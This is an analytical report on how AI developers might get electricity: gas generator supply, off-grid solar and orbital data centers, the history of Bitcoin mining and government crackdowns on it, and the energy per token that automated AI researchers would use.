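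Actual growth has still been fast. In June, Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. By October, operating capacity had almost reached 5 GW, the low end of the forecast for 2027.

### One developer's share of world output

The makers' figures give a rough total for world production capacity of about 56 GW a year, counting GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi, INNIO, Bloom and Caterpillar's turbine business. If these companies meet their 2030 targets, and Boom reaches the 2 GW a year it has promised, the total rises to about 89 GW. This assumes that Bloom stays at 2 GW.

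The table below shows how much of that output an off-grid developer would need each year if it built as many spares as Shackelford has.

| | Adding 5 GW of IT power a year | Adding 10 GW of IT power a year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators needed | 8.2 GW | 16.4 GW |
| Share of 2026 output (56 GW) | 15% | 29% |
| Share of planned 2030 output (89 GW) | 9% | 19% |
| Share of 2026 output without the three big turbine makers (6.1 GW) | 135% | 269% |
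| Share of planned 2030 output without them (15.5 GW) | 53% | 106% |

The last two rows matter more to a developer in a hurry, because the three big makers have sold most of their output for years ahead. These rows overstate the problem because they leave out engines from Caterpillar, Wärtsilä, Cummins and others. Even if including these makers tripled the 2026 figure to about 18 GW, a developer adding 10 GW a year would need 90% of it.

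The developer could make up the shortfall by buying turbine slots from other customers. At $2,000 per kilowatt plus the 46% premium, 16.4 GW of generators would cost about $48 billion. The data centers themselves would cost about $380 billion, based on Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, so a developer that could pay for the chips could probably pay for the generators too.

Its rivals could pay the same premium, though. AI companies ordered about 20 GW of on-site generation in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would order 80 GW in a year, more than the 56 GW these makers can currently produce for all customers.

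## Solar power with batteries, and data centers in orbit

A developer that can't get enough gas generators could build solar panels in the desert or put its computers on solar-powered satellites. Neither option needs a gas pipeline or an air permit, and satellites don't need land. So far, nobody has used either approach to run an off-grid data center of even 100 MW.

### Sizing a solar plant for a constant gigawatt

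Suppose a data center in West Texas draws a constant 1 GW, or 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. Panels there that turn to follow the sun average about a quarter of their rated output, so each gigawatt of panels makes 6 GWh on an average day. Suppose also that the panels run the site directly for nine hours, batteries run it for the other fifteen, and the batteries lose 10% of what they store. The site then needs:

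(9 GWh + 15 GWh ÷ 0.9) ÷ 6 GWh per GW ≈ 4.3 GW of panels

It also needs 15 GWh of batteries. At 5 acres per megawatt, the panels would cover about 34 square miles, one and a half times the area of Manhattan.

That is enough for an average day, but in December each gigawatt of panels might make only 4 GWh a day, and less on cloudy days. Gas engines could fill the gap, supplying perhaps 15% of the year's electricity. The table compares this design with three others. Its figures are based on assumed prices of $1 per watt for installed panels, $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, $1,850 per kilowatt for engines and $3 per MMBtu for gas, and on the 0.13 capital recovery factor used earlier. The design without gas has enough panels for December and enough batteries for two extra days without sun.

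| | Gas only | 44% solar | 85% solar | No gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | None | 1.8 GW | 4.3 GW | 6.4 GW |
| Batteries | None | 1.6 GWh | 15 GWh | 63 GWh |
| Gas engines | 1 GW | 1 GW | 1 GW | None |
| Land for panels | None | 14 square miles | 34 square miles | 50 square miles |
| Equipment cost | $1.9 billion | $4.0 billion | $9.1 billion | $19.0 billion |
| Cost per MWh, with gas | $53 | $73 | $139 | $282 |

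These costs leave out land, spare engines and switchgear, so actual costs would be higher in every column. The 44% design is cheap because its panels mostly power the computers directly, so it needs few batteries.

Solar power with gas backup uses less fuel than gas alone, but the 85% design needs as much engine capacity as a gas-only site, so the developer still has to compete for generating equipment. It also needs nearly the same gas connection, because on a day without sun the engines would burn about 206,000 MMBtu, or more than 500 truckloads of gas. Switching off the computers instead of running backup engines would waste about $1.2 billion of capital a year, several times the annual cost of the engines.

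The air permit does get much easier to obtain. At the illustrative emission rate that Holbrook and colleagues use for engines with pollution controls, 1 GW of engines would emit about 970 tons of nitrogen oxides a year if they ran constantly, but about 145 tons if they ran 15% of the time. That is well under the 250 tons that trigger major-source review. A legal limit on running hours would also be believable, since the site wouldn't normally need the engines.

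The 85% design costs about $750 million a year more than gas alone, or $3.8 billion over five years. A finished gigawatt that sits idle wastes about $3.8 billion in six months, so solar is worth the extra money if it brings the power at least six months sooner.

### Published costs and build times

The best-known case for off-grid solar is a December 2024 study by researchers from the payments company Stripe and two energy companies, Paces and Scale Microgrids. They studied plants that combine solar panels, batteries and backup gas generators. According to Xataka On, they found room for 1,200 GW of these plants in US deserts, and a design with 44% solar power was already competitive with gas. North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* contrasts the design with renting generators, which can cost over $300 per MWh.

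The study estimated that reaching operation would take around two years, according to a passage that Shadow quotes on an online forum. That is the optimistic end of its range, since it allowed one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction, or two to four in total. OpenAI's gas-powered site in Shackelford County was about to start eleven months after its partners ordered the engines. Solar is faster than a combined-cycle plant whose turbine arrives in 2031, but it isn't clearly faster than gas engines for a developer that can get them.

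S&P Global (2026) compared a dedicated combined-cycle gas plant to solar with batteries as power sources for a hypothetical 627 MW data center in West Texas. It notes that the data center's operator bears the power plant's financial and reliability risks in either case. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* uses rental prices for AI chips to estimate the value of getting power earlier.

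Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, but a conventional site converts the power to alternating current and back. In *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, leaving out those conversions cut the cost of solar power by 17%, or 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, on average across the continental United States. That implies costs of about $410 per MWh with the conversions and $340 without them. Both are far above the costs for the 44% design, probably because they include cloudy regions and more storage. An AI cloud could break even at $210–410 per MWh, so it could barely afford solar power at those prices.

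Batteries are a poor way to store summer power for winter, because a battery that cycles once a year earns back very little of its cost. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) proposes making hydrogen from surplus solar power and storing it in underground salt caverns. That would remove the need for gas, but the developer would have to find a suitable salt deposit, get permission to use it and build a hydrogen plant.

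### What developers have built

Crusoe, the builder of OpenAI's Abilene site, and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small solar-powered data center in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025. It has 12 MW of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used electric-car batteries. The panels probably produce about 3 MW on average, which the batteries could supply for most of a day. Holbrook and colleagues report that the data center was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, and that Crusoe plans to expand it to 20 MW.

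Downtime of 0.8% would waste only about $63 million a year at a gigawatt site. But the Sparks site has the grid as backup, so its record doesn't show how reliable solar and batteries would be alone. Supplying a constant gigawatt would take about 350 times as many panels as the Sparks site has. Crusoe is also working on off-grid designs with the solar company Erthos, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. Another off-grid project, for a cryptocurrency miner in Tonopah, Nevada, has 7 MW of panels, according to PCIM's *The grid can't keep up with AI*.

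An off-grid solar site with no engines running needs extra equipment to keep its electrical network stable. Most solar inverters follow a voltage that something else sets, so the site has to buy grid-forming inverters, which set the voltage themselves. It also has to buy synchronous condensers to supply fault current.

The panels and batteries come mostly from China, which makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and an even larger share of the lithium iron phosphate cells in most grid batteries. American factories can assemble plenty of panels but import many of the solar cells. Supply is ample, since 4.3 GW is less than 1% of the panels the world installs in a year. China could block exports, or the United States could block imports. Either would stop a developer from expanding, but finished sites would keep running because their panels last for decades.

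The developer still needs permission to use the land. Much of the southwestern desert is federal land, where a large plant needs a lease and an environmental review. Private land avoids the lease, but assembling 34 square miles of it means dealing with many owners, and often with a county that can refuse permission.

### Data centers in orbit: the plans and the first flights

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so it stays in sunlight almost all the time. It therefore needs few batteries and far fewer solar panels than a site on the ground. Several companies want to put AI chips in such orbits.

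| Company | Plan | Flown by early December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to a million Starmind satellites | No Starmind satellites | First satellites in late 2027 |
| Google | Project Suncatcher, clusters of satellites linked by laser | One satellite with four chips | A year of tests in orbit |
| Starcloud | 88,000 satellites with 20 GW of computing | One satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip | Two 8-kilowatt satellites in 2027 |

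Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, has proposed another 51,600 satellites, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*.

SpaceX's first design, AI1, would supply 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, about as much as one rack of AI servers uses. SpaceX will first test computing hardware on its Starlink internet satellites, according to Yicai's *SpaceX Gets First Space Data Center License* (Hu 2026). Each Starmind satellite would be 70–75 meters across (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). On December 1, Nvidia announced a computing platform it designed with SpaceX for the Starmind satellites (Wall 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

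Google's satellite launched on October 1. Its chips run for 15 minutes at a time and then shut down to cool. Starcloud launched its H100 chip in November 2025 and says it has trained a model in space. It raised $250 million in August, partly to buy launches that it hasn't been able to book (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket retires in 2028, so Starcloud hopes to use Starship, SpaceX's larger rocket. It would then depend on SpaceX, a competitor, for every satellite it launched.

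Starship is barely in service. It first reached orbit and released satellites on September 28, 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). On its next flight, in November, SpaceX recovered the upper stage for the first time but not the booster.

### How much a gigawatt weighs

On Earth, fans and water carry heat away from chips. In space, a satellite can only radiate it. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates the size of the panels and radiators for 1 MW of IT power. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes the satellite uses 1.25 MW in total, all of which becomes heat. A radiator at 77°C gives off about 651 watts per square meter and absorbs about 150 from the sun and the Earth, so the satellite needs:

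1,250,000 watts ÷ (651 − 150) watts per square meter ≈ 2,500 square meters

A one-megawatt data center in orbit needs about 2,500 square meters of radiators and 5,600 square meters of solar panels. A one-gigawatt data center would need a thousand times as much, or 2.5 square kilometers of radiators and 5.6 of panels. The radiator area needed falls with the fourth power of the radiator's temperature, so running it 10% hotter, measured from absolute zero, would shrink it by nearly a third, but the chips would have to tolerate the heat.

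Turyshev calculates that the panels weigh 16.9 kilograms per kilowatt of IT power and the radiators 12.5. The rest of the spacecraft brings the total to 34–59 kilograms. According to Introl, Elon Musk's SpaceX told regulators that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 GW of computing, which works out to only 10 kilograms per kilowatt. The table shows what launching 1 GW would cost at each weight.

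| Launch price | At 10 kg per kW | At 40 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|
| $3,400 per kg, about what Falcon 9 customers pay | $34 billion | $136 billion |
| $1,000 per kg, ARK Invest's estimate of SpaceX's cost | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| $200 per kg, a common target for Starship | $2 billion | $8 billion |

The satellites replace the buildings, cooling and power plant of a site on the ground, which cost about $19 billion per gigawatt by the earlier estimates. The chips cost roughly the same in either place. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching the satellites would have to cost no more than $475 per kilogram in total to match the ground. Turyshev uses a wider range of ground costs and gets a limit of $250–1,000 per kilogram, excluding communications and operations.

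The weight therefore matters more than the launch price. Suppose launches fall to $200 per kilogram and satellites cost $1,000 per kilogram to build. At Musk's weight, a gigawatt in orbit costs $12 billion, less than on the ground. At Turyshev's, it costs $48 billion, which is $29 billion more than on the ground. A finished gigawatt on the ground would have to sit idle for almost four years to waste that much, so at Turyshev's weight even a developer in a great hurry would do better to wait for the grid.

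*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes reaching the lower weight by spreading the chips across the back of the solar panels, so that the same surface collects sunlight and sheds heat. The satellite would supply 16 MW and fit on one Starship. If Starship carries 100 to 200 tonnes, that is about 6 to 12.5 kilograms per kilowatt. Nobody has built such a satellite, and almost every component would be custom-made.

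*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) also finds launch costs modest compared with the cost of a data center, but it uses Musk's figure for satellite weight and assumes a launch price of $200 per kilogram. Google researchers Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues think launch prices may reach that level by the mid-2030s (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025). In January 2026 Musk said that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) calls the economics unproven. Musk's date looks far too early unless SpaceX gets both Starship and a very light satellite working almost immediately.

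Data centers in orbit are also harder to repair and upgrade than those on the ground, where technicians replace broken parts and owners swap old chips for new ones. Turyshev calculates that if a satellite has a 10% chance of failing permanently each year, the cost of its computing rises by 27% over five years. If its chips also lose 20% of their competitive value each year, the cost nearly doubles.

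Sending data to and from the ground is a weaker objection, at least for chatbots. The 1 MW satellite in Turyshev's example has a 10-gigabit link and can exchange about 9 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing. A query that uses 0.3 watt-hours and exchanges 10 kilobytes of text needs only about 0.03 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. Training a large model is harder because the chips must constantly exchange results with each other. Google's design puts 81 satellites within a kilometer of a central point to keep their laser links short. If each had the power of an AI1, the cluster would have about 10 MW, so orbit suits running finished models better than training the largest ones.

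### The approvals that remain

SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on January 30, 2026, and the FCC approved its Starmind satellites about ten months later, on November 25. A million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would supply 120 GW. Louisiana's commission took about as long to approve 2.3 GW of gas plants for Meta.

The FCC's main role is to assign radio spectrum. Starmind will communicate mostly by laser, which doesn't need a spectrum license, and may use its assigned radio frequencies only for backup and emergencies. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX must stop any transmission that causes harmful interference. The FCC hasn't yet decided whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere.

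The American Astronomical Society, Amazon's satellite business and the satellite operator Viasat objected, citing interference, crowding, debris or damage to astronomy. The FCC said effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). SpaceX has loose deadlines, with one satellite due in orbit by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040.

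Four other American companies on the Secure World Foundation's list of orbital data center projects still need the FCC's approval. The companies all want dawn-dusk orbits, which are limited. No agency sells positions in low orbit, but the first company to arrive makes it harder for the others to operate safely.

Each launch also needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which reviews the environmental effects of each launch site. The FAA has approved Starship launches from pad 39A at Kennedy Space Center, according to KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing*. Data also has to reach the ground, and every country licenses the ground stations on its territory. SpaceX can send Starmind's data through Starlink, which already has ground stations. A rival would have to pay for a relay service or build its own ground stations,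 and Turyshev estimates that each laser station would cost $5–50 million.

Putting data centers in orbit therefore frees a developer from dealing with utilities, counties and air regulators, but makes it dependent on two federal agencies and, unless it is SpaceX, on a launch company. The federal government could stop the program by withholding launch licenses.

### What each could add by 2028 and 2030

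A developer that already had land and permits in December 2026 could perhaps finish a 1 GW solar site by the end of 2028. One starting from nothing would more likely have a few hundred megawatts by then. By the end of 2030, 3 to 5 GW seems possible. Supplying 5 GW with the 85% solar design would take about 170 square miles of land and 21 GW of panels, roughly half of what the United States installs in a year.

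Data centers in orbit will add much less capacity by 2028. A Starship carrying 100 tonnes could launch 2.5 MW of computing at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or 10 MW at Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt. If SpaceX devoted 20 flights to Starmind in 2028, it would add 50 to 200 MW. With 200 flights in 2030, more than Falcon 9 has ever made in a year, it would add 0.5 to 2 GW. Launching Musk's 100 GW a year would take 10,000 flights annually, or 27 a day, even at his lower weight.

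## Cryptocurrency mining: fast growth and state crackdowns

Bitcoin miners needed large amounts of electricity several years before AI developers did. They got gigawatts, mostly without waiting for new power plants, and several governments then tried to stop them.

Bitcoin is a digital currency with a public ledger. Miners' computers guess numbers until one of them solves a puzzle, which lets its owner add the next block of transactions and collect 3.125 new bitcoins. The network adjusts the puzzle so that this happens about six times an hour. The average price in the third quarter of 2026 was $70,855, according to 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), so all the world's miners together share about:

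3.125 × 6 × 8,760 hours × $70,855 ≈ $11.6 billion a year

Miners take in roughly $61 for each megawatt-hour they use, assuming their electricity use hasn't changed since late 2025, while an AI cloud takes in at least $1,000. Miners therefore need cheap power, but it doesn't have to be reliable. A recent mining machine draws about 5.3 kilowatts. If it costs $5,000, a gigawatt of machines costs about $0.9 billion, compared with $30 billion for a gigawatt of AI hardware, so a miner loses little by switching off for an afternoon or spending a month moving. The machines also fit in shipping containers and need only a simple building.

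### How fast mining grew

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates Bitcoin's electricity use, which nobody measures directly, from the network's computing power and the efficiency of the machines that miners could run at a profit. The figures below for 2021 and 2022 come from Neumueller's *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (2023). The 2023 figure comes from EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), which cites the same Cambridge index. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025) gives the 2024 estimate, and TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* gives preliminary results for December 2025. The 2018 figure is a rough calculation from the network's computing power and the efficiency of the Antminer S9, a popular machine at the time, and assumes every miner used one. Both inputs come from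 Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026).

| Period | Electricity, as a yearly rate | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 22 TWh | 2.5 GW |
| 2021 | 89 TWh | 10.2 GW |
| 2022 | 95.5 TWh | 10.9 GW |
| 2023 | 120 TWh (range 67–240) | 13.7 GW |
| June 2024 | 138 TWh | 15.8 GW |
| December 2025 | 190 TWh | 21.7 GW |

The range for 2023 shows how uncertain these estimates are. Cambridge estimated 104 TWh for 2021 until Neumueller found that its model assumed too many old, inefficient machines. The last two rows rely on surveys of companies with about half of the network's computing power, so a change of method may explain part of the growth after 2023. But even if the estimates are far off, mining still uses several times as much electricity as in 2018. By the end of 2025 it used about 22 GW, while the world's AI chips would have needed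 at most about 30 GW.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, estimated in 2024 that mining used 0.6% to 2.3% of the country's electricity. It started from Cambridge's range for worldwide mining and assumed that the US share was still 38%, as it had been in January 2022. As a check, it searched company reports and news articles and found 137 mining sites in the country. The 101 sites with known capacity could together draw 10,275 MW. At 80% utilization, they would use about 70 TWh a year, near the top of the range.

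The United States had only 3.4% of the world's Bitcoin mining in January 2020. Its mining grew fastest in 2021, from roughly 1.0 GW in January to 4.5 GW a year later. This estimate combines the computing power recorded in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) with the average machine efficiency for 2021 in Neumueller's revised model, 63.6 joules per trillion guesses. The extra 3.5 GW is about three times what the largest AI data center draws today, but it was spread over many companies and sites.

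### Where the power came from

Miners looked for electricity that nobody else was using. In China, many bought surplus hydropower in Sichuan during the rainy season, then trucked their machines to coal-burning regions such as Xinjiang for the dry season. A miner in Xinjiang explained in a Reuters story republished by GulfBase (2025) that the region still produces more electricity than its transmission lines can carry away.

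In the United States, miners revived power plants that were running far below capacity. Output at five small plants that EIA tracked in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania rose sharply after miners arrived in 2021. Another mine drew power directly from Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant, where Amazon later bought its campus. In Texas and North Dakota, miners took containers of machines to oil wells and generated electricity from gas that the owners would otherwise have burned off.

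Texas also had spare grid capacity for customers who would switch off when asked. ERCOT enlisted up to 1,530 MW of large customers, many of them miners, to cut their demand at peak times. In the third quarter of 2026, Riot Platforms, a miner with two large Texas sites, earned $24.7 million in curtailment credits, equal to about 14% of its revenue.

An AI developer could use only some of these sources. An oil well produces far too little waste gas to power a gigawatt site, and a Sichuan dam with surplus power for half the year suits only operators that can move elsewhere for the other half. The underused plants and Texas grid connections are more useful, but miners secured many of them first.

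### China's ban

In May 2021 China's central government announced a crackdown on mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation. By late June provinces had ordered most mines to close. Global computing power for mining fell by up to 40%, according to Verdict. K33's *China failed to ban bitcoin mining* (2022) gives China's share in April as 46%, or roughly 4.5 GW. A 40% fall means nearly all of China's mines must have stopped, at least briefly.

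The network's computing power reached a low on June 27 and was almost back to its earlier level by December 21. Miners shipped machines abroad, especially to the United States and Kazakhstan, and bought new ones. Finding places to run them was harder. Neumueller cites evidence that even the latest machines sat in warehouses because data centers had no room for them.

Some miners never left China. Cambridge gets its location data from mining pools, groups of miners that combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools reported no mining in China in July and August, then 1.9 GW in September. Cambridge's researchers doubted that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. They thought many miners had already been running, using foreign proxy servers to hide their locations. By January 2022 China had 21% of the world's mining, or about 2.5 GW, which was more than half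 of what it had before the ban.

The easiest way to find a mine is by its high electricity use. Ben Gagnon, who now runs a mining company, once kept a small mine at his girlfriend's parents' house in Taipei. Tully (2026) reports in *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner* that it used ten times as much electricity as a typical home, and that the police raided the house almost weekly because they suspected a marijuana farm. Gagnon wasn't breaking the law, but he moved the mine after a couple of months. China's underground miners reduced the risk of being found by spreading their machines over many small sites and using power from outside the grid, such as small dams.

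The ban has weakened since then. By the end of October 2025, China had 14% of global mining according to one index, while the data firm CryptoQuant estimated 15–20%. The whole network used about 21.7 GW, so China's share was between 3.0 and 4.3 GW, close to the level before the ban. Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Industry sources told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that much of the new activity was in Xinjiang.

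Miners could hardly have hidden 3 GW from a state-owned grid unless some local officials tolerated them. The likely reason, according to GulfBase's article, is that some cash-strapped local governments had overbuilt data centers and had electricity to spare. The central government shut down almost the whole industry in a few weeks, but it didn't keep up enforcement when local officials had a reason to ignore the mining.

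### Kazakhstan, Iran and New York

The table shows what happened to mining in four countries, using the same conversion from computing power to electricity.

| Country | Earlier level | January 2022 | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.5 GW (April 2021) | 2.5 GW | Total ban |
| Kazakhstan | 1.7 GW (October 2021) | 1.6 GW | Higher taxes and action against unregistered miners |
| Iran | 240 MW (August 2021) | 15 MW | Temporary shutdowns during power shortages |
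| United States | 1.0 GW (January 2021) | 4.5 GW | No national restriction |

Kazakhstan had 18% of the world's mining by August 2021, after miners arrived from China. Repeated power cuts followed late that year, and in January 2022 the government shut down the internet for a week during violent protests, which also stopped mining. The government also raised taxes on miners and began pursuing those who hadn't registered. Mining in January was only 9% below its October peak, but Kazakhstan's share of mining outside the United States then fell from about 21% that month to about 11% in a 2024 survey that the Congressional Research Service cites. The survey covers only half of the industry, so the size of that decline is uncertain.

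Iran ordered miners to stop from May to September 2021 because of summer blackouts, and again that winter. The state power company offered rewards to people who reported illegal mines. Cambridge still recorded about 240 MW in August, during the first ban, but almost nothing by January. Some Iranian miners probably hid their locations, as Chinese miners did, so the real fall may have been smaller than the recorded 94%.

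New York's response was much milder. In 2018 its utility regulator let municipal utilities charge miners a special rate, because the miners' demand could raise other customers' bills. In November 2022 the state began a two-year moratorium on new air permits for fossil-fuel plants that power on-site mines. The moratorium did not affect existing plants or grid-connected mines.

A state review found 11 operators in New York with a combined demand of 7.7 TWh a year, or about 880 MW on average. Generators on the miners' own sites, the kind of supply the moratorium applied to, provided only 1.6 TWh of that, or about a fifth. Miners could still ask for grid power, and they had requested about 790 MW more through 2026. The state published its review as a draft in May 2025, about six months after the moratorium ended.

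The federal government had even less success finding out how much power miners used. EIA began a mandatory monthly survey in early 2024 but dropped it on March 1 after miners challenged it in court, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Turning mines into AI data centers

AI developers have begun to take over the grid connections that miners secured. In March 2024 the miner Core Scientific agreed to turn a site in Austin, Texas, into an AI data center for CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. Gagnon's employer, Bitfarms, decided to do the same with its sites from Quebec to Washington State, and renamed itself Keel Infrastructure. In July 2026 Keel got local approval for a 96 MW AI data center in Sherbrooke, Quebec. According to *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (Amir, 2026), the data center developer AiOnX paid that amount in June 2026 for a large stake in another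 miner, Genesis Digital Assets, and plans to convert its sites.

Riot's conversions are the largest of these. Its campus in Rockdale, Texas, a former aluminum smelter site, has a 700 MW grid connection, according to Finviz's *Riot Platforms Pivots To AI, Lands Massive Data Center Deal With AMD*. Riot first leased 25 MW there to the chip maker AMD. In August 2026 it leased 191 MW to an AI lab that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). In November it leased 910 MW at its other campus, in Corsicana, to the same lab for 15 years. Moadel (2026), in *Riot Platforms Soars 20% on Earnings and $28 Billion Corsicana AI Lease*, values that lease at $28 billion.

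| Site | IT power | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Rockdale, first part | 96 MW | December 2027 |
| Corsicana, first phase | 400 MW | September 2027 |
| Corsicana, second phase | 200 MW | January 2028 |
| Corsicana, third phase | 310 MW | July 2028 |

The Rockdale date comes from Techstrong.it. If Bloomberg is right about the tenant, the two leases will give Anthropic about 1.1 GW, slightly more than it has at New Carlisle today. But a site with an existing grid connection still takes time to prepare. The first part of Rockdale is due 16 months after the lease, about as long as Amazon took to reach a gigawatt at New Carlisle. At Corsicana, Riot promises powered sites at a construction cost of about $6 million per megawatt. That is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for everything in a data center except the computing hardware, so the tenant may have to build much more before its computers can run.

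Corsicana's grid connection may also be too small. Riot had 1.7 GW of approved power at its two campuses when it announced the AMD lease, which leaves 1.0 GW for Corsicana. That is enough for 910 MW of IT power only if the PUE is below 1.1. Riot has either won approval for more power since then or expects unusually efficient cooling.

The rent shows how much an early connection is worth. The tenant will pay about $1.8 billion a year, or $226 for every megawatt-hour the site's computers could use, and will pay for electricity separately. Mining brings in about $61 per megawatt-hour, and the miner has to buy its electricity out of that. Riot estimates that construction will cost $5.5 billion, which would take about $0.7 billion a year to recover at the 0.13 capital recovery factor used for other facilities. The tenant is probably paying most of the other $1.1 billion to have a gigawatt connection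 in Texas in 2027 instead of waiting for one.

A developer adding 5 GW a year would use up this supply within two years, even if every miner sold. The 101 American mines in EIA's count averaged only about 100 MW each, and at a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, their connections could support 7.3 to 8.6 GW of IT power in total. Miners have added capacity since that count, but many of their sites lack the fiber connections or water that an AI data center needs. In the survey reported by TheEnergyMag, only about 10% of miners had moved any power to AI or similar computing. More than 40% of the rest were definitely considering it, and the main obstacle was the cost of conversion.

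Miners are also asking for fewer new connections in Texas. EIA reported in early 2024 that miners had requested 41 GW from ERCOT. By December 2025 their requests had fallen to about 20 GW, while other data centers had requested about 165 GW.

### Could a government stop an AI developer the same way?

China's covert miners survived partly because they could divide 2.5 GW among hundreds of small sites. A developer training a large AI model needs its chips close together, and a proxy server can't hide a gigawatt site. Epoch AI can track such sites by satellite, whereas EIA couldn't determine the capacity of 36 of the 137 mines it found. A developer that only runs finished models could spread them over smaller sites, but it would still have to buy chips from a few well-known suppliers and serve customers over the internet.

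AI developers would also find it harder than miners to leave. They could ship their chips, which account for most of a site's cost, but they would need another site with gigawatts of power, cooling and fast network connections. Miners ran out of places to put their machines in 2021, even though power was the only one of these they needed.

An AI developer's main advantage over miners is political. China's government saw mining as a financial risk and a waste of electricity, but treats AI as a national priority. In the United States, three federal departments and agencies have defended xAI's turbines in court, and Louisiana changed its rules to get power plants built for data centers. American miners had some support too, including a working group that Texas set up in 2021 to help the industry, and their lawsuit ended EIA's survey within weeks. But no miner could claim, as xAI did, that the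 military depended on its computers.

That support may be weakest during a power shortage. Kazakhstan and Iran turned against miners after blackouts, and local opposition to AI data centers has already led some American counties to declare moratoria. Miners in Texas avoided some of this conflict by switching off when the grid was short of power. An AI developer could do the same, but its idle chips would cost it far more than idle mining machines cost a miner.

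## How much power a large population of automated AI researchers would need

A developer that can't get more power can still use the power it has differently. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, the developer could run a very large number of them at its existing sites and improve its models without a new grid connection. How much the models could improve this way would depend on how much electricity each automated researcher needs and how much more the experiments need.

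Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. One watt is one joule (J) per second, so:

number of AI workers = power available ÷ (energy per token × tokens per second per worker)

An AI worker generating 50 tokens a second needs 50 watts at 1 J per token, so 100 MW can run two million of them. At 10 J per token, each needs 500 watts, and 100 MW can run 200,000. Fifty tokens a second is roughly four times the speed of human thought, which Dean (2025) puts at about ten words a second in *Compute Forecast*. The forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year.

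### Energy per token in 2026

In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of a server with two Nvidia Blackwell chips running a fairly small open model. The server used 0.92 J per token when it handled many conversations at once, about 30 J when it worked on one mathematics problem at a time, and 58 J when it ran a single coding agent. It drew about 1.4 kilowatts in all three cases, so the difference came from how fast it produced tokens. The chips have to read the model from memory for each new token, and a busy server uses each reading for about 20 conversations. With a single agent, each reading produces only one token, and the chips wait while the agent runs commands and tests. The agent's context, the text the model has to take into account, also grows as it works.

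A lab would run thousands of agents side by side, so 58 J is too pessimistic in that respect. But it would also use a much larger model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates what the world's 3.4 million most advanced Nvidia chips could have done at the end of 2025 with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. They could have written between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model had to read first. If each chip needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, they all need about 5.8 GW:

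5.8 GW ÷ 20 billion tokens per second ≈ 0.3 J per token

5.8 GW ÷ 500 million tokens per second ≈ 12 J per token

The first figure is for requests where the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, and the second is for requests where it reads 128,000. Research agents are closer to the second case. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long tasks of this kind now dominate the work of AI servers, and that agents can reuse stored calculations for more than 95% of their context. Epoch AI assumes that the chips process all of the context afresh, so 12 J is probably too high for Kimi.

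The best commercial models are probably larger than Kimi. GPT-5.5's price per token is 7.5 times Kimi's, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin while Kimi is sold at close to cost. A GPT-5.5 token would then cost about 3.75 times as much to produce. If energy use rises in proportion to production cost, each GPT-5.5 token takes between 1.1 and 45 J.

| Case | Energy per token | Power per worker at 50 tokens a second | Workers on 100 MW |
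|---|---|---|---|
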